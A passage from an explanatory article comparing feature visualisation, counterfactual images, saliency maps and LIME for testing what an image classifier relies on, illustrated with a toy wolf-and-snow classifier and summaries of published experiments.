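# Visualisations, Saliency Maps and LIME: How They Compare for Checking What an Image Classifier Relies On

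## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or grades of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Its developers train it on labelled pictures and then count how often it labels new ones correctly. This count does not show what in the pictures leads to the answers, and researchers have developed many explanation methods to find that out. Some methods produce a new image, either by optimising one until the classifier scores it highly for some class or by altering a real photograph until the classifier's answer changes. Others score the parts of an existing photograph by how much each contributed to the answer. Saliency maps compute these scores with calculus, while LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides patches of the photograph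 and records how the output changes.

To test whether an explanation method finds the features a classifier relies on, we need a definition of "relies on" that is independent of the method's explanations.

### Logits and gradients

The network computes a score, called the *logit*, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step, softmax, converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of "wolf" can therefore rise because the "wolf" logit rose or because the logits of other classes fell. The logit is the better quantity to explain because it doesn't have this ambiguity.

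The *gradient* of a logit is a list of slopes, one for each pixel (in a colour image, one for each colour value of each pixel). Each slope gives the rate at which the logit changes when that value alone goes up by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat the gradient as a linear approximation of the network. Close to a given image I₀, the logit behaves like

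S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the gradient at I₀ and b is a constant. If the classifier really were linear, the weights w would settle the importance of each pixel once and for all. A deep network is far from linear, so w holds only for that image and for small changes to it. Taking a car out of a street scene is not a small change.

### Spurious features

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on a hand radiograph. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears mainly on radiographs from one age group, a classifier can use it to identify that group. As they also say, judging a feature to be spurious takes domain expertise, since the pixels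 alone don't show whether the feature is meaningfully connected to the task.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists cases that arose unintentionally: a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, and a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss such cases because the test images often come from the same collection as the training images and carry the same markers or tags. The fault becomes apparent when the model is used at a hospital with different markers. Experimenters also add spurious features, called *planted features*, to training data on purpose, so that they know the right answer before they test an explanation method.

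Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data and the task, not on whether a particular model uses it. A model can be trained on biased data without learning to use the bias.

### Reliance as the result of an intervention

A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. This is a causal definition, and correlation cannot stand in for it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, illustrate the difference with a bicycle classifier. Suppose that cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. Take the photographs that contain bicycles and edit out the cars. If the "bicycle" score hardly moves, the model does not rely on cars, however often the two occur together. They write the average effect of a feature C on the output f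 as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

The *do* marks an intervention, in which someone makes the feature present or absent and leaves everything else unchanged. This differs from sorting existing images by whether they have the feature.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that a method can give a feature a high score even when the feature has no effect on the classifier's answer. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough training images, the network returned the same answer when they flipped a bar's colour, so colour had zero effect. They then tested *concept activation*, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues that measures how sensitive a class logit is to a concept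 the user defines with example images. It gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the strong correlation between colour and class caused the high score.

A related mistake is to assume that a network uses any information present inside it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to see whether it can recover an attribute from the network's internal activations. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes decodability, meaning that a probe can recover the attribute, from reliance. A probe might well recover a bar's colour from the activations of a network whose answers do not depend on colour.

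### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues turned the definition into a number. Their *spurious score* concerns one feature and the one class, j, that the feature accompanied in the training data. The tester collects images that lack the feature and that the model assigns to some class other than j, and adds the feature to each. The score is the share of these images that the model now assigns to j:

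score = P(answer with the feature added is j | answer without it is not j).

If a tester pastes the hospital tag onto 1,000 radiographs that the model had placed in other age groups, and the model now classifies 900 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 on any of their planted features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 on all of them for every class. They could then test explanations on models whose reliance on those features was known.

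The wide gap between the cut-offs suits an experiment that needs clear cases, but models in ordinary use may well fall inside it. The score also measures only changes in the model's answer. If a tag raised the "pre-puberty" logit of every image, but never enough to change the model's answer, the score would be 0 even though the model relies on the tag by the definition above.

### Interventions on photographs

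Pasting a tag into an image is easy, but most features are harder to change on their own. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. Measuring its reliance on gender would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. They approximated such edits with an image generator, but warn that the generator is open to the same confounding, so asking it for a bicycle may also produce a car.

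*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal of objects from images. A multimodal language model names the objects in an image, a segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model fills the outlined area with plausible background. The drop in the class score measures how much the classifier relies on the removed object. In the paper's worked example, a class of parrot, removing the regions labelled "parrot" or "macaw" lowered the score drastically on average, while removing the beak or the eye lowered it very little. The system's generated explanation was that the classifier does not depend mainly on beaks and eyes. That may be true, but removing the parrot also removes its beak and eye, along with a much larger area of the image, so the two drops are hard to compare.

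Reliance is also hard to measure for features that have no outline, such as texture or colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tests reliance on shape by shuffling patches of the image, and reliance on colour by turning the image grey, then measuring the effect on classification. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, suppressing shape did more damage than suppressing texture. Earlier tests, which forced the model to choose between the shape of one object and the texture of another, had usually found a preference for texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that these results need not conflict, because the two tests measure different things. But it also argues that suppressing shape and suppressing texture may remove unequal amounts of the information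 that identifies the class, so a larger loss of accuracy need not mean greater reliance. Any claim that a model relies more on one feature than another must therefore specify the edits used to test it.

### Where, what and in which direction

A correct finding that a classifier relies on a feature can still leave out most of what an auditor wants to know. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine three portraits given to a model that estimates age. For each face they drew a *heat map*, a picture of the contribution scores laid over the image, and all three maps marked the eye region. According to their further analysis, the model had put the first face in the group aged 3 to 7 because of its large irises and round eyes, and the last in the group over 60 largely because of wrinkles around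 the eyes. The heat maps showed the correct region but not which of its properties the model had used. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism about colour, pattern and texture, which can all occupy the same pixels.

Where the evidence lies, what property of it matters, and whether it raises or lowers a class's logit are separate questions. For example, snow may raise the "wolf" logit and a collar may lower it, but a map that records only the strength of an effect will mark both in the same colour.

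Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, while a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. The table below compares the main kinds. The superpixel in its last row is a patch of adjoining, similar pixels that the method treats as one feature.

| Explanation | Scope | Where | What | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation: an image synthesised to raise the output of a class or a neuron | Global | No | Yes, if a person can recognise it | Upward only |
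| Counterfactual image: a copy changed as little as possible so that the prediction changes | Local | By comparison with the original | Yes, if the change is recognisable | Yes |
| Saliency map: a heat map made from gradients | Local | Yes | No | Only if it keeps the sign |
| LIME: a score for each superpixel | Local | Yes, to the nearest superpixel | No | Yes |

The "direction" entry for saliency maps needs some care because Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. Even when the sign is kept, *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, explains that a positive value means only that the class score would go up if that pixel's colour values went up. In a patch of snow, a positive value therefore shows that brighter pixels would raise the score, but not what would happen if the snow were grass.

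At least for modern classifiers, feature visualisation and the saliency map both come from a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who computed both from the gradient of the class logit with respect to the image. For the visualisation, they adapted an optimisation method that Erhan and colleagues had published in 2009 to synthesise one image per class. Unlike a saliency map, this image is not specific to a particular photograph.

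Local and global explanations can't easily substitute for each other. Kim and colleagues observe that a person has to go through local maps picture by picture to draw a conclusion about a whole class. Averaging the maps over a dataset is quicker, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that this assumes the shortcut contributes from the same place in every image. Conversely, Achtibat and colleagues point out that a synthesised image may show what a neuron responds to without showing whether that neuron mattered in a given classification.

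Besides concept activation, the experiments include one other kind of explanation, *training-example ranking*, which orders the training images by their influence on a given prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) supplied a method for this.

### A toy model

In a real network the true reliance is rarely known, so it helps to have a classifier small enough to work out by hand. The one below is a caricature of the classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper on LIME, whose makers deliberately trained it to answer "wolf" when there was snow. Its "wolf" logit is

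f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5.

Here a is the animal evidence (how much the animal looks like a wolf) and s is the amount of snow, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The term min(s, 0.5) is the smaller of s and 0.5, so snow counts fourfold until s reaches 0.5, and any further snow adds nothing. The classifier outputs "wolf" when f is above 0 and "husky" otherwise.

For an image with a = 0.6 and s = 0.9, the logit is 0.6 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.1, and the classifier's output is "wolf". We can intervene by setting either a or s to zero and leaving the other unchanged.

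| Image | a | s | f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | wolf |
| Snow removed | 0.6 | 0 | −0.9 | husky |
| Animal removed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | wolf |

Removing the snow lowers the logit by 2.0 and changes the classifier's answer. Removing the animal lowers the logit by 0.6, and the classifier still answers "wolf" when only the snow is left. The classifier relies on both features, since both edits lower the logit, but on this image it relies more on the snow.

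The result depends on the size of the edit. If a tester removes only some of the snow, taking s from 0.9 to 0.6, the logit stays at 1.1, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that snow is irrelevant. The ranking also depends on the image. On an image with the same animal and only a dusting of snow (s = 0.1), the animal matters more, because removing it lowers the logit by 0.6, while removing the snow lowers it by 0.4.

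Over all possible images, the model is a poor detector of wolves. Without snow, the logit cannot exceed 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model classifies even a perfect wolf on grass as "husky". Adding snow to the level of 0.9 raises the logit to a + 0.5, which is above 0 whatever the animal. Every snowless image therefore changes to "wolf", and the spurious score for snow is 1.

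## Images synthesised to excite a class or a neuron

Feature visualisation, also known as *activation maximisation*, adjusts an image until a network responds to it as strongly as possible. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in training, which adjusts them so that the network gives the right answers on a fixed set of images. The response to maximise can be the logit of a class or the *activation* (output) of a single *neuron*, one of the many units inside the network.

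In symbols, the method searches for the image x that maximises

f_c(x) − λR(x),

where f_c(x) is the logit of class c, R(x) is a penalty (the *regulariser*) that should be large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nobody has an exact formula for a natural-looking image, so every penalty in use is a stand-in, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out. The search runs as a loop:

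1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute f_c(x) − λR(x).
3. Compute the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixel values.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the quantity.
5. Return to step 2.

Fel and colleagues go round this loop 256 times for each image.

### Why the results look like noise

Without the penalty, the loop tends to produce meaningless fine-grained patterns that strongly excite the target, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, the logit is roughly linear in them, and the slopes have an average size of 0.01, then moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A person would hardly notice the change. A recognisable dog would also raise the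 "dog" logit, but nothing in f_c(x) favours it over these patterns.

The amount of this noise varies between networks. Fel and colleagues connect it to *adversarial examples*, which are images with tiny alterations that change a classifier's answer, and networks trained to resist such alterations produce less of it. Newer architectures can be noisier than older ones. When Fel and colleagues synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the results had much more energy in high frequencies (detail that alternates over a few pixels) than ImageNet photographs do, even with an established remedy. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

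### Penalties, random shifts and waves

The simplest regulariser is a *norm penalty*, such as the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values on the assumption that they are unnatural. A *smoothness penalty* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that neighbours in a natural image are usually alike. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove edges and other detail along with the noise, so some researchers have used a filter that blurs flat areas and preserves edges. But if a classifier relies on a fine texture, such as the weave of a fabric, any smoothing may hide the feature an auditor is looking for.

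With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at each step before showing it to the network, so the image has to score well on average over all these versions. A small shift disrupts static that depends on the exact position of each pixel, but leaves a dog's head recognisable. The assumption is that anything the network really detects will survive small movements. Deeper networks need more and larger transformations. According to Fel and colleagues, a popular 2017 method by Chris Olah and colleagues used at least a dozen transformations for VGG, and no number of transformations makes it work on modern architectures.

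The 2017 method also made the loop adjust waves instead of pixels. A *Fourier transform* describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. Each wave has a *magnitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (its position). The program amplifies the broad waves, so broad shapes form more easily than fine ripples. This assumes that the important features are mostly broad. Fine ripples can still form, and in deep networks they eventually do.

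Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, rules them out. It fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the loop adjust only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the loop can still form objects. MACO needs no λ and only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks would recognise the images by making 500, each for a different class, and giving them to six other classifiers. The six recognised between 82% and 97% of the images made from a ResNetV2, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. For images made from a vision transformer, the range was 48% to 84%, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 method.

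A study with 174 people also tested whether MACO's images help people predict what excites a neuron. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a different part covered in each, and had to choose the copy that excited a given output neuron more. Participants who had seen MACO's images for that neuron chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no synthesised images. Ordinary photographs would have been a harder comparison, since earlier studies had found them more useful than synthesised images.

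A natural look has drawbacks, however. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and added noise from MACO, the logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. They also warn that an image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs to show a spurious feature. For example, if a classifier relies on a faint high-frequency artefact of one hospital's scanner, MACO might never show it, because it fixes the artefact's magnitude at the average for ordinary photographs.

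### Image generators and text prompts

A stronger remedy is a *generative prior*, an image generator that has learned from many photographs what images look like. The loop adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the results look realistic even for large networks. This assumes that the generator can draw whatever the classifier relies on and adds nothing of its own. Fel and colleagues, and Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) in *VITAL*, object that nobody can tell whether a given part of such an image comes from the classifier or the generator.

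In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) compare their method with an earlier one on the class "bee" in an older ImageNet classifier. The earlier method, which used a generative adversarial network (GAN), produced bees. Theirs produced flowers without bees, which suggests that flowers alone can excite the class. The GAN could only produce images like those it had learned from, so it may have hidden the classifier's reliance on flowers.

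DiffExplainer uses a *diffusion model*, a generator that begins with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. It replaces part of the prompt with a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that doesn't have to match any real word. In each round, the diffusion model draws an image, the classifier scores it, and the gradient runs back through both models to update the soft prompt. Pennisi and colleagues use a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps, because the gradient has to pass through each one. They also draw new starting noise each time, since otherwise the prompt would work for only one noise pattern. A user can fix other words in the prompt. For example, putting "a texture of" before the soft prompt makes the method search for textures that excite the class.

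Nobody can read a soft prompt, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a successor by some of the same researchers, searches for actual words. It starts with the sentence "a picture of a … with … and …" and has BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fill in the blanks. The loop influences BERT's choices by adjusting only a soft prompt placed before the sentence. The classifier's gradient is often too weak for the search to succeed, so DEXTER also rewards BERT for choosing words that excited the target in earlier rounds. In one run for the class "patio", the search passed through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before it settled on "patio".

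That run shows a limit of words as explanations. "Patio" is the correct name of the class, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the classifier responds to paving, garden chairs or the wall of a house. Both methods also maximise the probability of a class rather than its logit, so some of what appears in their images may be there because it lowers the logits of other classes.

### Tests on Salient ImageNet

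Both papers tested their methods on Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the five most important neurons for each class as *core* (responding to the object itself) or spurious. The labels apply to one classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

Pennisi and colleagues chose 90 classes, with 15 for each possible number of spurious neurons from zero to five. For each neuron, they synthesised ten images that excited both the neuron and the class. A segmentation program then measured how much of each image was filled by the object the class is named after. They counted a neuron as spurious if the object's average share fell below a threshold, reasoning that the classifier had recognised the class without the object.

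The results agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time for animals and other animate classes whose five neurons were all core or all spurious, and agreement was also high for inanimate objects. It fell to about 50%, roughly what coin tosses would give, for the 60 of 90 classes that had a mixture of core and spurious neurons. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the labels, because the labellers had judged each neuron from heat maps and similar local explanations. If the labels are that unreliable, the agreement of more than 80% is also weaker evidence.

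One hundred graduate students in computer science rated, from 1 to 5, how closely synthesised images resembled the parts of real photographs highlighted by heat maps. DiffExplainer scored 3.08, and an older method that optimises the pixels of a photograph scored 2.40. These scores measure agreement with the heat maps, so any mistakes in the heat maps affect them too.

Carnemolla and colleagues used 30 classes. The top five neurons were all spurious for 15 of these classes and all core for the other 15. For each class, they had a diffusion model generate 100 images from each of four kinds of prompt, then counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

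| Prompt | Spurious classes (%) | Core classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 |

For the core classes, DEXTER's ten-minute search for each class did little better than typing the class name. On the spurious classes it did 20 percentage points better, as one would expect if the classifier needs context that the class name alone doesn't bring into the image. However, results varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 points for DEXTER and 39 for the class name, so 15 classes are too few to estimate the advantage very precisely.

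A further experiment comes closer to testing what the classifier relies on. DEXTER has a language model write a report on each class from captions of the synthesised images. Carnemolla and colleagues added visual cues from these reports to a plain prompt with the class name, then generated new images. The average share that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 64.73% to 81.06%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing lowered the share by 17 points.

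This changes the prompt, though, and a longer prompt changes much more than one feature of the image. For "balance beam", the plain prompt never produced an image that the classifier recognised. A prompt that added athletic clothing, an indoor training hall and several other cues did so 27 times out of 100. The classifier may rely on the training hall, or the generator may draw a better balance beam when the prompt mentions a hall. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to edit the hall out of the image and leave the beam as it was.

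### The toy model

For the toy classifier of wolves and huskies, the "wolf" logit is f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, where a is the animal evidence and s is the amount of snow. Suppose the loop starts from a faint image with a = 0.1 and s = 0.1, where the logit is −1.0. The slope is 1 for a and 4 for s. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, the first round raises a to 0.2 and s to 0.5. After that, more snow has no effect, and eight further rounds bring a to its limit of 1. The logit is then 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, its highest possible value.

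Any image with a = 1 and s of at least 0.5 reaches the same maximum. A loop that started at s = 0.8 would leave the snow at 0.8, so the depth of snow in the final image can depend on the starting noise. The penalty 0.25(a² + s²) removes this dependence. The slope for a becomes 1 − 0.5a, which stays positive up to a = 1. The slope for s is positive up to 0.5 and negative above it. The loop therefore always ends at a = 1 and s = 0.5, a clear wolf in moderate snow.

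With a heavier penalty of 2(a² + s²), the slope for a is 1 − 4a, so the loop stops raising a at 0.25, while s still climbs to 0.5. The new picture shows a faint animal in the same amount of snow. The classifier is the same, but a person who saw this picture would probably think snow mattered more to it than if they had seen the first one.

The synthesised image correctly shows that both the animal and the snow count towards "wolf", but it doesn't show which had the larger effect on the classification of a given photograph. The image is the same for the photograph with a = 0.6 and s = 0.9, where snow had the larger effect, and for the one with only a dusting of snow, where the animal did.

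### How little a maximum reveals

The strength of each effect is also missing. Consider a second classifier whose "wolf" logit is

h = 2.8a + 0.4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5.

It has the same highest value, 1.5, on the same images, and the same lowest value, −1.5, on an image with neither animal nor snow. With the penalty 0.25(a² + s²), it produces the same synthesised image, a = 1 and s = 0.5. But on the photograph with a = 0.6 and s = 0.9, the two classifiers respond to the edits in opposite ways.

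| Edit | First classifier (f) | Second classifier (h) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1, wolf | 0.38, wolf |
| Snow removed | −0.9, husky | 0.18, wolf |
| Animal removed | 0.5, wolf | −1.3, husky |

An auditor with only the synthesised image could not tell the classifier that depends heavily on snow from the one that barely uses it.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a general limit on how well a user can predict the output for a new image from feature visualisations. It assumes that feature visualisation works perfectly and gives the user the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with those two values. Always guessing the midpoint between the values gives an error of at most half the distance between them. No other way of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because for any prediction method and any function f, there is another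 function f′ with the same visualisations on which the method's largest error is at least that half-distance.

This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the standard way to minimise their errors, and even for *monotonic* functions, which either never fall or never rise as their inputs increase. A second theorem shows that the user can't even reliably tell whether the output for a new image will be nearer to the highest value or the lowest. Of the types of function Geirhos and colleagues examined, the visualisations guarantee exact predictions only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input.

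The theorems show that every network has a misleading counterpart, but not that ordinary training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues say that the counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, and leave open how often it does. They also acknowledge experiments in which people used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would excite a neuron. In their view this doesn't contradict the proof, since people can happen to read a particular neuron correctly but can't know in advance which neurons those will be.

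### How networks process the synthesised images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network processes synthesised images the same way as photographs. They took Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and made ten images for each of ten classes with the 2017 method. A network computes its answer in a series of *layers*, each working on the output of earlier ones. For every layer, they measured how similarly two images activated its neurons by correlating the rank orders of the activations. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

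In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza or aeroplanes are. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

A reviewer suggested that the synthesised images might score badly because they are unlike the training images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still produced much more similar activations than a synthesised image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although synthesised images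 may differ from the training images far more than these photographs do.

The experiment covers one network and one way of making the images. It also measures similarity, which is different from reliance. If a synthesised "wolf" is full of snow, and adding snow to photographs of huskies changes the classifier's answer to "wolf", the classifier relies on snow, even if it processed the synthesised image oddly. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this in the advice they draw from their results, which is to use feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and to combine it with other methods.

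A high similarity would not be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a neuron that responds only to the grass. If the synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass, it will pass their test without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its answers on photographs, so an outside auditor can't assume the visualisations are accurate.

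Some newer methods produce images that the network processes more like real photographs. Fel and colleagues measured how far synthesised images lay from real photographs of the same class inside a vision transformer, and found a distance of 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the 2017 method. *VITAL*, by Görgün and colleagues, records the activations that real photographs of a class produce in several layers, then adjusts the synthesised image until its activations have a similar distribution. This makes repeated patterns, a common fault of older visualisations, rarer because they would produce too many high activations. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

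But the photographs can bring in features the network doesn't rely on. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects a bird's beak. Other neurons respond to the grass in the same photographs, so plain matching would reproduce the grass too. When visualising a neuron inside the network, they therefore give more weight to activations that contribute to that neuron. Without this weighting, a hospital tag in all the reference radiographs could turn up in the synthesised image even if the classifier ignored it.

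*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens the features that excite the chosen neuron. It reports that the network processes the resulting images much as it processes natural ones. This is less surprising than it would be for images that began as noise, because much of the photograph remains. Starting from a photograph also makes the explanation local to that image. However, the optimisation only strengthens the neuron's response, so the classifier's answer may not change.

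## Images changed until the prediction changes

A *counterfactual image* also starts from a photograph, but the search for one succeeds only if the classifier's answer changes. It is a copy of the photograph, altered as little as possible, that the classifier assigns to a different class. For a photograph classified as "wolf", it shows what would have made the answer "husky". In symbols, given a photograph x and a target class k, the search looks for the image x′ that minimises

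d(x, x′), subject to the classifier assigning x′ to class k,

where d is a distance between images.

Most programs solve a related problem that suits gradient methods better. A 2017 method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues minimises L(x′) + λ·d(x, x′), where L shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the target and λ sets how strongly the method penalises distance from the photograph. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead fix a maximum distance ε and maximise the probability of k among all images within ε of x, because λ has no direct interpretation. Their version can go well past the point where the classifier's answer changes, so its result may not be the smallest change.

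### How the choice of distance alters the explanation

The toy classifier's "wolf" logit, f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, is 1.1 for the photograph with animal evidence a = 0.6 and snow s = 0.9. The answer changes to "husky" when the logit falls to 0. Removing the animal alone doesn't lower the logit that far, so every counterfactual must have s below 0.5 and satisfy a + 4s = 1.5. Many pairs of a and s meet these conditions, and which one is selected depends on how distance is measured.

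Suppose d is the sum of the absolute changes. Below 0.5, a unit of snow moves the logit four times as far as a unit of animal evidence, so changing the snow always achieves the same effect with a smaller d. The smallest change lowers s from 0.9 to 0.225 and leaves a at 0.6.

Euclidean distance squares each change before adding, so one large change adds more to the distance than two moderate ones. The solution divides the change in proportion to the slopes, 1 to 4. Snow falls to about 0.265 and the animal to about 0.441.

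In a real photograph, snow may also cover many more pixels than the animal does. If it covers five times as many, changing the snow by a given amount per pixel adds about five times as much to a distance that sums pixel changes as changing the animal does. Erasing the animal then lowers the logit with a smaller total change, and the snow only has to change enough to produce the rest of the drop.

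| Distance | Animal (a) | Snow (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| Euclidean | 0.441 | 0.265 |
| Sum of absolute changes, snow counted fivefold | 0 | 0.375 |

All three counterfactuals have a logit of exactly 0. A person who saw only the first would think the snow was responsible. The last shows a patchy snowfield with no animal in it.

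A program that follows the gradient from the original photograph would find none of them. At s = 0.9 the slope for snow is zero, so the program would change only the animal, and even with the animal gone the logit would be 0.5.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the two toy classifiers that feature visualisation could not. For the second classifier, h = 2.8a + 0.4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, the counterfactual of this photograph lowers a from 0.6 to about 0.464 and does not change the snow, with either unweighted distance.

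However, a counterfactual does not rank features by how much they contribute. With the same animal and a little snow (s = 0.1), the first classifier predicts "husky", and removing the animal would lower the logit more than removing the snow. Yet the smallest change that produces "wolf" is to add snow, raising s to just over 0.225.

### Why a naive search returns noise

Every possible change in the toy model means something to a person, but most changes to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels don't. If the slopes again average 0.01 over the 150,528 values, closing a gap of 6 between two logits takes a change of 6 / (150,528 × 0.01), or about 0.004, in every value, which is roughly one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Turning the wolf into a husky would also change the prediction, but the result would be much further from the original image. In feature visualisation,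 the optimisation only fails to rule out noise, whereas here the distance term favours it. Boreiko and colleagues note that the same objective is used to produce adversarial examples.

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) gave a smile classifier a known flaw by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to its own. Wachter's method then produced a face covered in small swirls. The swirls changed the output for smiling but not the output for arched eyebrows, so an auditor would have learned nothing from the image about the smile classifier's reliance on eyebrows.

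### Robust classifiers and sparse changes

One remedy is to explain a robust classifier, whose training includes correctly labelled adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Boreiko and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with robust versions of the same network. The ordinary network became highly confident in the target class without any meaningful change to the image, while the robust networks became highly confident only when features of that class appeared.

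They also compared three distances. The l₁ distance is the sum of absolute changes, the l₂ distance is Euclidean, and the l₁.₅ distance raises each change to the power 1.5 instead of 1 or 2. The l₁ changes gave a few pixels extreme, unnatural colours. The l₂ changes spread across the whole image, including the background, while the l₁.₅ changes mostly stayed on the object. In a small study, 18 machine-learning researchers looked at counterfactuals for 94 images and marked the ones they found realistic, meaningful for the target class, or subtle yet understandable.

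| Distance | Realistic (%) | Meaningful (%) | Subtle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l₁ | 23.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| l₁.₅ | 38.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| l₂ | 33.8 | 64.0 | 41.5 |

The l₁.₅ images scored statistically significantly higher than the l₂ images for realism and subtlety, but even they looked realistic less than 40% of the time.

This approach has the advantage of using no generator, so everything in the image comes from the classifier. It exposed a flaw when counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, contained a watermark, which Boreiko and colleagues traced to a bias in the training photographs. The drawback is that most classifiers in use aren't robust. The robust network classified only 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, which is low for ImageNet. An auditor who explains a robust substitute may miss what the original relies on, though the watermark finding did carry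 over to other ImageNet classifiers.

### Edits through an autoencoder

Other methods restrict the images rather than change the classifier. An *autoencoder* has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z (its *latent code*), and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an image. A decoder trained on faces mostly produces faces, so changing z should give a different face rather than noise.

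Cohen and colleagues use a simple version, called Latent Shift:

1. Encode the photograph as z₀ = E(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's output for D(z₀) with respect to the latent code.
3. Subtract λ times this gradient from z₀ and decode the result.
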